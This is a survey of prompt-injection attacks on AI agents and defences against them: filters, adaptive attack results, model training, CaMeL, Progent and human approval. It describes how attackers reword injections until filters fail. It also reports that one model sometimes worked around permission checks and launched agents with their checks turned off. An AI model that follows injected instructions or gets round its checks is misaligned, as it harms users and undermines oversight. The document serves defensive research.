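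Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios, covering filters and other defences. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison is not quite fair, because a crowd can try many different starting ideas and the search ran only once per scenario. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

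These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. The search program received the filter's score and verdict after every attempt, and the human participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Security researchers usually assume a well-informed attacker because designs tend to leak, and a defence that works only while it is secret may stop working without anyone noticing. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their success rates therefore poorly predict how often criminals will succeed, but they are good evidence that a near-zero attack success rate in a static test doesn't rule out a successful attack.

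### A newer filter and stronger attackers

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on their own filter, BrowseSafe-Guard. The filter checked each web page before an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could read it, and replaced flagged pages with a notice. The automated attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks.

| | No filter | BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
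| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average attempts, counting failures as 64 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The filter blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections and cut the injections' success rate by about two thirds. Against an attacker with 64 attempts, it cut the success rate by only a tenth. It was more effective against attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, cutting the success rate within 64 attempts from 82% to 67%.

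The filtered agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks of that kind, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The result of an adaptive test also depends on which model attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had up to 16 cooperating copies of a model search for injections in 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted Gemini 3.8 Flash's attacks for 150 attempts in practically every scenario. When the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, the target resisted for 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and for the full 320 in 66%.

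That experiment tested the model alone, because Google's outside defences were off. The attackers' goals were also random harmless actions, such as logging someone's blood pressure, and a model might be more suspicious of a request to send out tax documents. But if better models are also better attackers, as these results suggest, a vendor's adaptive test will soon be out of date. In a smaller run with Google's outside defences on, Kurakin and colleagues used a weaker attacker against an older Gemini model and succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The two experiments used different models and scenarios, so comparing them doesn't show how much the defences contributed.

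### Nine configurations and three planted secrets

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) studied how long defences last. They put three made-up secrets, including an authentication token, in a chatbot's system prompt. An automated attacker then tried to extract them through the chat, making ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off.

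| Defence | Round in which the secrets leaked |
|---|---|
| Input filter (pattern rules and a model as judge) | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated priority of system prompt over user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Output check in application code | Never, in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | Never, in 500 rounds |

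All four defences that relied on the model to protect itself failed, as did the input filter. None of the five had leaked all the secrets in the first 25 rounds, so a tester who stopped after 250 attacks would have judged them much too favourably. The attacker typically got nothing, or a few fragments of the instructions, for dozens or hundreds of rounds and then everything at once.

The output check was ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues repeated the 500 rounds three times for each of the two configurations that included it, and nothing leaked in what they count as 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the figure for each configuration.)

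The researchers argue that an input filter has to recognise endless ways of asking for a secret, while an output check has to recognise only a few known secrets. That argument is sound, but the test also favoured the output check. The scoring program looked for the exact secrets, the chatbot's name and exact runs of words from the system prompt. The output check blocked much the same text, so a zero was close to guaranteed. The researchers acknowledge that an answer that gave away a secret in other words could have escaped both the output check and the scoring program.

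Leaking planted secrets is also a much narrower problem than hijacking an agent. The email assistant's vendor could use such a check to keep a password out of the assistant's answers. But there is no fixed string to look for in an email to the wrong person, and the contents of the tax documents are appropriate in an answer to the employee who owns them. The test covered only single messages typed by the user, not indirect injection. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing and which the paper recommends.

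One result is more favourable to input filters than the paper's conclusion. When Deep and colleagues removed the output check but kept all the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none leaked a complete secret. When each of those defences was used alone, all three secrets had leaked. This was a single run, but it suggests that an input filter can be useful as one of several layers even if it fails quickly alone.

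### The arithmetic of trying again

If a filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others, it catches all of 20 attempts with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one gets past is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

After 14 attempts, the attacker has a better than even chance of getting past the filter, and after 100 the chance is above 99%. To keep it below 5% over 20 attempts, the filter would need to detect about 99.74% of them. Getting past the filter is only part of the attack.

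Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. If the attacker sends the same email 20 times, a filter that always gives the same text the same score will catch all 20 or none, so the 20 emails amount to one attempt. Some combinations of agent and task are also far harder to attack than others, and repeating an attack on a resistant one achieves little. Both effects make the formula too pessimistic.

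An attacker who finds out why an attempt failed can improve the next one. An attacker can also reuse text that gets past one customer's filter, because it will probably get past the same filter at every other customer with the same settings.

Both effects appear in Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 under adaptive attack in coding tasks, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, and in Chen and colleagues' test of the agent with BrowseSafe-Guard. The third column gives the formula's result for the success rate of a single attempt.

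| System | Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (4.7% on one attempt) | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard (1.4%) | 8 | 10% | 60.4% |
| | 64 | 59% | 84.2% |

Opus 4.5 did better than the formula predicts, probably because almost no attack worked in some scenarios. The filtered agent did far worse than predicted. The first attempt against it was an old injection from a web page and the later ones were tailored to the agent, so the result of the first attempt was a very poor predictor of the result of the eighth.

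A vendor therefore shouldn't multiply out its detection rate over repeated attempts and present the result as a forecast. The 64% figure is mainly a reminder that a small chance of missing one attack can become a large chance of missing at least one over many attempts. Narisetty and colleagues similarly write that a defence whose failure rate climbs with repetition "reduces incidents; it does not bound them".

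### What a beatable filter is still good for

Many attackers, such as website owners who plant text for any passing bot, may never adapt to a particular victim. Chen and colleagues' filter blocked nearly all the pages with injections that nobody had revised. Nasr and colleagues call filters useful but limited, and accept that they are fairly easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Spam filters are similar in that they don't stop a determined fraudster, but few companies would run a mail system without them.

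Filters also force attackers to make more attempts, though not many more in these tests. The median number of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 13 to between 21 and 46, and the average in the BrowseSafe-Guard test rose from about 10 to 17. A program in a laboratory can easily make a few dozen attempts. This is harder against a real employee, because each attempt requires another email and a wait until the employee asks for a summary, and a failed attempt may produce no reply. Filters give less protection if the attacker can practise elsewhere first. Prompt Guard 2, for example, is free to download, and practising on a private copy leaves no trace in the vendor's logs.

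If the filter keeps a log, attempts on the live product leave a record. One flag is weak evidence when most flags are false alarms, but several flags on the same sender are much stronger evidence. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails and its errors are independent. Only about one in 1,000 senders who write 20 harmless emails would collect three or more flags. An attacker who made 20 attempts against a filter that catches 95% of them would almost certainly collect more than three. The vendor could then block the sender, look for related messages and check what the assistant did with any that got past. In practice, more innocent senders would reach three flags because errors are not independent. A security newsletter, for example, may trip the filter every week. The vendor also has to be able to link the attempts, and someone has to read the log before one succeeds.

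A vendor can retrain a filter on the attacks that beat it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that training on a fixed collection of attacks is enough, because in their tests new attacks still beat models trained that way. They find it more promising to search for new attacks during training, which has given image classifiers some real resistance to the kinds of attack used in training.

### WARD, a filter trained against an adapting attacker

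In May 2026, Cao and colleagues published WARD, a small web-agent filter trained in this way. It reads a page's text, a screenshot and the user's request. They first trained it on about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them malicious, and then added attacks designed to influence the filter's verdict.

In the last stage, a language model wrote new injections, using a memory of what had worked and failed. A second check discarded any that were implausible or no longer served the attacker's goal. The researchers trained WARD on the injections it had missed, and the attacker then started again on the improved filter. They ran three cycles, with up to five attempts per example.

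Without the second stage, the larger of WARD's two versions caught as few as 17% of the attacks in one test where the hostile text also targeted the filter. Both versions caught all of them with the second stage, even though the exact texts had not been in the training data. This is good evidence that retraining can fix a known weakness.

On static tests, WARD caught at least 99.6% of attacks. It flagged 0.2% to 0.4% of the steps agents took on harmless websites. The researchers then ran two adaptive tests.

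| Test | Attacker | Attack success, WARD's two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages not used in training | Same model and method as in training, up to 10 attempts | 3.12% and 5.62% |
| 1,700 texts from other tasks, such as summarising and writing code | Different model and method | 3.23% and 3.08% |

In the second test, attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Meta's Prompt Guard and 46% against DataSentinel, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

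These are the best adaptive results for any filter discussed here, but the tests were limited. The first test used the attacker that WARD had trained against, so WARD may have learned that attacker's patterns. Ten attempts is also very few. BrowseSafe-Guard's attacker had 64, and most of the defences Deep and colleagues tested looked sound for the first 250. In the first test, WARD's figures rose from close to zero after five attempts to 3% and 6% after ten, and the researchers didn't continue to see where they would level off.

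The second test is more convincing because the attacker and the kind of text were both new to WARD. However, the comparison covers only attack success, so a filter that flagged every unfamiliar text would also have scored well. WARD's low false alarm rates were measured on web pages, so a vendor couldn't assume they would hold for business email. Cao and colleagues exclude attacks that alter a page's image too slightly for a person to see, because they consider these less practical.

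No independent researchers seem to have tested WARD with a search as long as the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The code and models are public, so other researchers could run such a test with their own attacker and a few hundred attempts per page.

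## What protects an agent when the filter misses an attack?

Suppose the attacker rewords the planted email until the filter lets it through. The attack can still fail if the model ignores the instruction to forward the tax documents, if the assistant cannot carry it out, or if other software stops the outgoing email. These defences differ widely in cost and in how well they withstand repeated attempts.

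### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists four possible sources of a model's instructions: safety policies in system messages, developer guidance, user requests and information found online. Developers rank these sources by trust, in what they call an instruction hierarchy, and train models to follow the most trusted source when instructions conflict. For the email assistant, the text of a fetched email ranks lowest and should have no authority over what the assistant does, however official it sounds.

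To teach this, a developer writes many examples in which a less trusted source contradicts a more trusted one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each example, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In preference training, the developer pairs two responses to the same text, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection, and trains the model to favour the first.

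Either way, the model acquires only a tendency, whereas a parameterised query gives a database a fixed boundary. Measuring the tendency is the only way to know how strong it is.

### What the system cards report

Developers publish many of these measurements in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is one of the most detailed. It includes a static test by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Gray Swan chose 1,804 competition attacks that had worked on several models and used them in 37 scenarios.

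Fable 5.1 followed the injected instruction 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 1.0% when the attacker had 15. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models had no defences specific to injection during this test.

These scores depend heavily on the choice of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. The September card, which adds nine scenarios and 670 attacks, reports 4.8% for the same model.

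Anthropic also reports tests with more persistent attackers. In this table, an attacker wins a scenario if at least one attempt succeeds.

| Fable 5.1's task | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios won, no added safeguards | Scenarios won, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Adaptive | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding | Adaptive, stronger version | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
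| Operating a computer's screen | Adaptive | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | Static, developed against an older Claude model | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The safeguards in the first three rows are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browsing test added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

The attacker in the coding tests was adaptive only in a limited sense. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against Fable 5.1. It therefore had more exposure to the scenarios than a criminal would, but had not been trained against the model it was attacking.

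The probes cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate per attempt from 57% to 13%, but they saved only two scenarios from being breached because the attacker had 200 attempts. Anthropic calls this a stress test and argues that real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection when they try repeatedly.

All of those successful attacks were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that detects requests to misuse it for hacking and passes them to Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, the classifier passed on about 64% of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though these may have been the easier ones. The safeguard against hacking misuse had apparently weakened the protection against prompt injection, and a vendor that pays for Fable 5.1 gets this combination of models.

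Even so, models have improved quickly. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, attacks through a computer's screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In September, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in a similar setting. Any changes to the scenarios between the two cards are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Anthropic has since upgraded the model again (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

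The available figures for OpenAI's models are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80% against indirect injection. If robustness is the share of attacks that fail, the indirect attacks succeeded about 2.9% of the time against Sol and 4.2% against Luna. But Cross took the indirect scores from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card and does not say how many attempts were made or whether the attacks were adaptive, so the scores should not be used to rank these models against Anthropic's.

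OpenAI's previous generation also showed a gap between direct and indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for attacks through chat and a higher one for attacks through tools. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on attacks through connectors but 0.910 on attacks through function calls, the general way agents use tools.

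The best evidence on Google's models comes from the adaptive experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, in which Gemini 4 Argon successfully attacked a copy of itself in 34% of scenarios within 320 attempts. A later model, Gemini 4 Carbon, may be harder to attack. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and is advertising its benchmark, but its claim also implies that other static benchmarks had found no successful attacks.

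A low attack success rate is less reassuring when many people use the same model because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes.

### RAISED: resisting injections but finishing the task

Training a model to resist injections can also make it worse at its job. Dhouib and colleagues describe an agent that a user has told to change a password on its own. When a tool result says that a verification code is needed, the original model finds the code with its tools and finishes the task. After training with earlier methods, the model stops and asks the user for the code. The researchers attribute this to one-sided training, which often penalises a model for obeying a tool result and seldom rewards it for following legitimate guidance in one.

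RAISED, the method they published in October 2026, tries to avoid this problem in four steps.

1. A frozen copy of the model writes small simulated tasks, each with tools, a user's request and a program that checks for success. Many of the tasks require the agent to follow legitimate guidance in a tool result.
2. The frozen copy attempts the tasks, and the researchers keep runs that solve them.
3. The frozen copy writes injections and inserts them into the tool results. It does not have the user's request when it does this, since a real attacker usually wouldn't either.
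4. A second copy of the model, the student, learns to continue each run as the frozen copy did without the injection.

In the last step, the frozen copy reads the clean text and gives each possible next token v a probability q(v). The student reads the same text, sometimes with an injection added, and gives each token a probability p(v). Training reduces the difference between the two,

D = Σ q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v)),

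which is zero only if they agree on every token. The student therefore learns to act as if the injection were absent. It doesn't learn to distrust tool results in general, because the legitimate guidance is present in both versions of the text.

Dhouib and colleagues compared RAISED with SecAlign++, a form of preference training, and with the filter Prompt Guard 2. These are the results for Google's Gemma on AgentDyn, where every task requires the agent to follow legitimate instructions in what it reads.

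| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 34.1% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |

Both kinds of training nearly eliminated successful attacks, but only RAISED kept almost all of the agent's usefulness. On AgentDojo, RAISED reduced the attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the agent completed 80.5% of its tasks under attack, up from 64.0%.

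Further training with the older method, SecAlign++, can improve a model's security score while making it much worse at other tasks. On Nemotron, doubling the number of training steps reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a test of basic Python programming fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

RAISED helps less when the model is already resistant. On Qwen3.8-27B, it reduced the AgentDojo attack success rate from 5.8% to 0.9%, but Spotlighting, which only marks untrusted text and requires no training, also reduced it to 0.9%.

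All these attacks were static. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an automated attacker that learns from its successes, but it never succeeded against most of the defended models, so it had nothing to learn from. They sensibly don't count this as evidence of resistance and call adaptive attacks an open question. Earlier results give reason for caution. Narisetty and colleagues report that adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, which was trained with the same general approach as SecAlign++.

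The vendor of the email assistant could use RAISED only if it ran an open-weight model, because the training changes the model itself. A vendor that rents a closed model can choose a resistant one but has to rely on the model's developer for any further training.

### CaMeL: planning without reading the email

A vendor can also design the agent so that an injection does little harm even if the model follows it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes such a design, called CaMeL. It divides the work between two models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

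Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send a tax return to the address in the accountant's latest email.

1. The planning model receives only the employee's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program: find the accountant's latest email, extract the address, open the tax return and send it there.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
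3. The interpreter passes the email to the reading model and asks for an address. The reading model has no tools. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the reading model may return a wrong answer, but it can't delete anything.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. The address keeps a label showing that it came from an email, even after the program stores it under another name.
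5. Before the program sends the tax return, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might allow tax documents to go only to addresses that the employee typed or had already saved. If the address is neither, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the employee.

When the employee asks only for a summary, the program has no step that opens tax documents or sends mail. The attacker's email can't add one, because the planning model finished the program before anybody opened the email. The labels matter in the accountant example, where the plan already includes sending and the attacker only needs to change the destination. A forged message from the accountant, like the ones Choi and colleagues used, could fool the reading model, but the address would still be labeled as coming from an email.

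CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence, according to Narisetty and colleagues. None of the attacks that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, so a vendor would pay nearly three times as much to run the model. The vendor would also have to rebuild the agent around CaMeL's interpreter.

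An injected email can still make the reading model write a misleading summary, and the CaMeL paper says explicitly that the design does not try to prevent this. The paper also demonstrates two side channels, which are ways for private data to leak through a program's behaviour instead of its output. In one, an attacker causes an error, and whether the program stops reveals something about data the attacker can't read.

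In practice, some tasks can't be planned in advance. If an employee tells the assistant to read an email and add any proposed meeting to the calendar, the email has to influence what the assistant does. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for such designs. They note that in AgentDyn's tests, CaMeL and similar systems blocked too much in realistic tasks.

### The Rule of Two and least privilege

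CaMeL is an elaborate version of an old idea. In 1977, Kenneth Biba proposed a model of computer security in which a program that reads untrusted data loses some of its own trustworthiness, and may no longer change anything that requires more. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a much simpler way to apply similar reasoning. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

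- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If the task requires all three, Meta advises against letting the agent work unsupervised. A person should approve its actions, or the developer should find another reliable way to check them.

Willison's three conditions for data theft are nearly the same as Meta's three properties, but Meta's third property also covers changes such as deleting files or paying a bill. The email assistant has all three properties. The vendor can't remove the assistant's access to private data, since a mailbox is full of it. The vendor could limit the assistant to mail from colleagues, but a colleague may forward a stranger's message. The easiest change is to let the assistant read and summarise mail, but not send mail, delete it or open web addresses, including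 those of images.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. One that has no private data, but reads strangers' messages and posts on the company's public page, could publish whatever an attacker wrote. The one-session limit can also fail if the agent has memory. Untrusted text that it saves on Monday, when it can't send anything, may influence what it does on Tuesday, when it can.

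The Rule of Two is a special case of least privilege, the principle Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its task. Software can apply this principle to each request by giving the assistant a reading tool for summaries and adding the sending tool only when the employee asks for a reply. This helps little with a broad request, such as dealing with the inbox, because the assistant might need almost any tool.

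Least privilege also doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs. Cross gives the example of a finance agent that downloads raw data to summarise it, and can therefore download the same data when an attacker asks.

### Checks on each action

If the assistant needs to send email, the vendor can check each email before it leaves. Security engineers call software that does this a reference monitor. Narisetty and colleagues cite three requirements from a 1972 report by James Anderson: the monitor must check every action, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

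A line in the system prompt that forbids sending mail to strangers meets none of these requirements, because it works only if the model follows it. A rule in the mail software can meet all three. The software compares the recipient with a list and blocks the message if the address isn't there, whatever the model has read.

The tampering requirement also covers the agent. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, worked around broken permission checks. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was acting to finish the user's task, not to follow an attacker's instructions. Still, a vendor shouldn't let an agent change its own monitor's settings.

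The surrounding software can also contain ordinary bugs. In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. According to Cross, an injection could run unauthorised code because of how the toolkit connected the model's output to tools.

Rules about where data may go need the same care. A recipient list covers email, but the assistant might also leak the documents through an image address, a calendar invitation or a shared file. EchoLeak, for example, got past a list of approved domains. The systems that Narisetty and colleagues compared generally controlled leaks less well than actions. The output check that never leaked in the tests by Deep and colleagues had an easier task, because the exact text to protect was known.

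### Progent under adaptive attack

Progent, a system that Shi and colleagues published in 2025, has a language model write the rules for each task, because it would take a vendor a long time to write them for every possible task. The model reads the user's request and produces a policy stating which tools the agent may call and with which details, such as an amount or a recipient. Ordinary software then checks every call against the policy. The model can update the policy in response to tool results. A vendor can add Progent to an existing agent without rebuilding the agent.

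Progent's developers reported that it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested it independently with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that both acted as the agent and wrote the policy. In each of three AgentDojo settings, they combined eight user tasks with all of that setting's injections and ran everything three times.

Their adaptive attack targeted the policy updates. It presented the malicious action as a harmless step that somebody had already authorised, to try to get the model to add it to the policy.

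| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average share of tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think the polite wording meant for the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey. In banking, the adaptive attack did better by 1.8 percentage points. This difference is larger than either of the standard deviations they report (0.7 and 1.3), although they describe it as smaller than the normal variation between runs. Three runs are too few to establish a real effect.

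The email and calendar tasks can't show whether Progent works, because no attack succeeded there even without it. The small model read the injections and carried on with its summary. Excluding those tasks, the average attack success rate is 39% with no defence. With Progent, it is 6% for the standard attack and 4% for the adaptive one.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers wrote one attack with knowledge of the defence and did not revise it after failures. The test was therefore far less demanding than that of Nasr and colleagues, who gave their automated search 800 attempts per scenario. The researchers also work for LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools on the same principle. They acknowledge most of these limits and say the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

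In this test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and each task required about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A better model might write policies that block less legitimate work.

An attacker's main opening is an action that the policy permits. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to reply to a supplier. A policy that allows email to that supplier would stop the assistant from writing to a stranger, but not from including confidential prices in the reply. If the supplier is the attacker, they would then have the prices. Progent checks the name and details of each tool call but, unlike CaMeL, doesn't track where the details came from. Forged data could therefore get through if it produces a call that looks normal.

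### Asking the employee

When neither a rule nor a label can settle whether an action is legitimate, most designs require the user's approval. The assistant shows the employee the draft, the recipient and the attachments, and sends nothing until the employee agrees. This should work well against the planted email, because someone who asked for a summary of their inbox has good reason to be surprised by a request to send their tax documents to an unknown address.

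Approval requests protect less as they become more frequent. Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people agree out of habit. Browser warnings give some idea of how large the effect can be. In a 2013 study, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that people clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but fewer than a quarter of its warnings about malicious software. Many of the connection warnings were false alarms, so clicking through was often reasonable, but the same habit would also lead people to click through during a real attack. The difference between the two rates suggests that people pay attention to some warnings. A vendor would probably do better to ask for approval rarely, and only for actions that are hard to undo.

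Even an attentive employee can judge only what is on the screen, and some of those details may be forged, as in the attacks by Choi and colleagues on coding agents. The mail software should therefore generate the confirmation from the actual recipient and attachments, not from the model's account of them.

Some developers now replace many of these questions with automatic checks. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now defaults to "auto mode", which combines the probes on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. This combination reduced successful attacks in the browsing test from 29 to zero in 1,100 attempts. The test had no separate result for each part, so it is unclear how much the classifier contributed. A classifier doesn't get tired as a person does, but it can make mistakes that an attacker may learn to exploit.

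### What each defence guarantees, costs and misses

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Nothing; it stops some share of attacks | False alarms, lost content and a short delay | New wordings and forged data |
| Model training | Nothing; it makes the model less likely to obey | Work for the model's developer, and sometimes fewer completed tasks | Attacks that a persistent attacker finds |
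| Separate planning and reading (CaMeL) | Untrusted text can't add actions to the plan, if the interpreter works correctly | 7 percentage points fewer tasks on AgentDojo, nearly three times the tokens, and a rebuilt agent | Misleading summaries and side channels |
| Fewer tools and permissions | The agent can't take actions for which it has no tool or permission | Features that users may want | Misuse of the tools that remain |
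| Rules on tool calls (Progent) | The agent can't make calls that the policy forbids | In one small test, a fall from 45% to 27% in tasks completed under attack | Harmful calls that the policy allows, and mistakes in the policy |
| Human confirmation | Nothing happens without approval | The user's time and attention | Hasty approvals and forged details |

The guarantees in the table apply to the agent's actions and depend on software that people have to configure and maintain. They still protect better against a patient attacker than a filter with a high detection rate does, because rewording an email doesn't give the agent a tool it lacks or add an address to its list of allowed addresses.

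An assistant that only summarises doesn't need the sending tool, so the vendor loses very little by withholding it. But an attacker could still get the assistant to write in its summary that the bank needs the employee to call back on a certain number. The assistant takes no forbidden action, so the permissions and the rules on tool calls don't block this. Only the filter and the model's training can keep that sentence out of the summary.

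## Should a certification require input filtering, and how could an auditor test it?

Vendors have a good reason to use filters, because permissions and tool rules can't stop a misleading summary. Whether a certification should require filters is harder to decide, because an auditor can easily confirm that a filter exists without learning much about whether an attack would succeed. A rule requiring an outsider to attack the whole agent and report the results would probably be more useful to buyers, though it is harder to write and much more expensive to apply.

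### The case for a requirement

The argument for requiring filters depends on four claims: prompt injection is common enough to matter, filters reduce it at modest cost, buyers can't check an agent's protection themselves, and vendors will spend too little on protection without a rule.

OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models, but few losses from it have been confirmed. The payment card industry had better evidence when it wrote a similar rule for websites. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) cites forensic analyses of stolen card data, which found that attackers often got in through web applications, particularly by SQL injection. Nobody has comparable evidence for agents. A standards body could reasonably require input filtering before the losses appear, but it would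 be relying on demonstrations of attacks.

The claim about filters holds up fairly well for attacks not adapted to the defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of known attack, with 420 cases of each, on an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The Prompt Guard filter reduced the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 10.3%, and the PIGuard filter reduced it to 3.3%. Without an attack, the agent completed about as many tasks with either filter as with none. Under attack, it completed 44.5% of its tasks with no filter, 33.8% with PIGuard and 25.5% with Prompt Guard. On Llama-8B, another small model, both filters also reduced task completion when there was no attack. The reduction is therefore modest for some agents and considerable for others, and filters do much worse against attackers who adapt.

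The claim about buyers is probably the strongest. A customer can at most look at a settings page, and a small company has nobody with the skill to test a vendor's product by attacking it. But this supports publishing test results as much as requiring a filter.

Vendors may underinvest in protection because the data at stake is the customer's and the vendor may never hear of a theft. If buyers can't tell a well-protected agent from a poorly protected one, they won't pay more for the better one. AWS lists common failings that fit this explanation: companies check user messages rigorously but neglect tool outputs, retrieved content and memory, and they set up filters once and never adjust them. This is weak evidence, because AWS sells filters and gives no figures. Model developers, however, have made their models far more resistant within a year without any rule requiring it. They publish attack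 success rates that customers can compare, which gives them a reason to improve.

### The case against

A rule that names a technology may remain in force after the technology stops being useful. The AICPA avoids this by keeping its criteria technology-neutral, and AIUC called its advice to the Financial Stability Board "outcome-based and vendor-neutral". He et al. trained Qwen3-4B to resist injections, and the known attacks then succeeded only 0.5% of the time without any filter. A vendor with such a model would gain little from adding Prompt Guard, which might stop the agent from completing many tasks. AIUC could reply that it revises its standard every quarter and can drop a requirement that has become pointless. That reply is less convincing for a standard that changes every five or ten years.

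A weak filter could also satisfy the rule, as B005's screenshots illustrate, and better records would not solve this. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes filters that a language model derives from a product's design documents. Each verdict comes with a reason, and each rule can be traced to its source, as an auditor would want. With GPT-4o as the judge, the input filters classified 73% of test inputs correctly in a personnel application and 70% in a security one. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this useful as a first line of defence, but an auditor who checked only the records could miss that more than a quarter of the verdicts were wrong.

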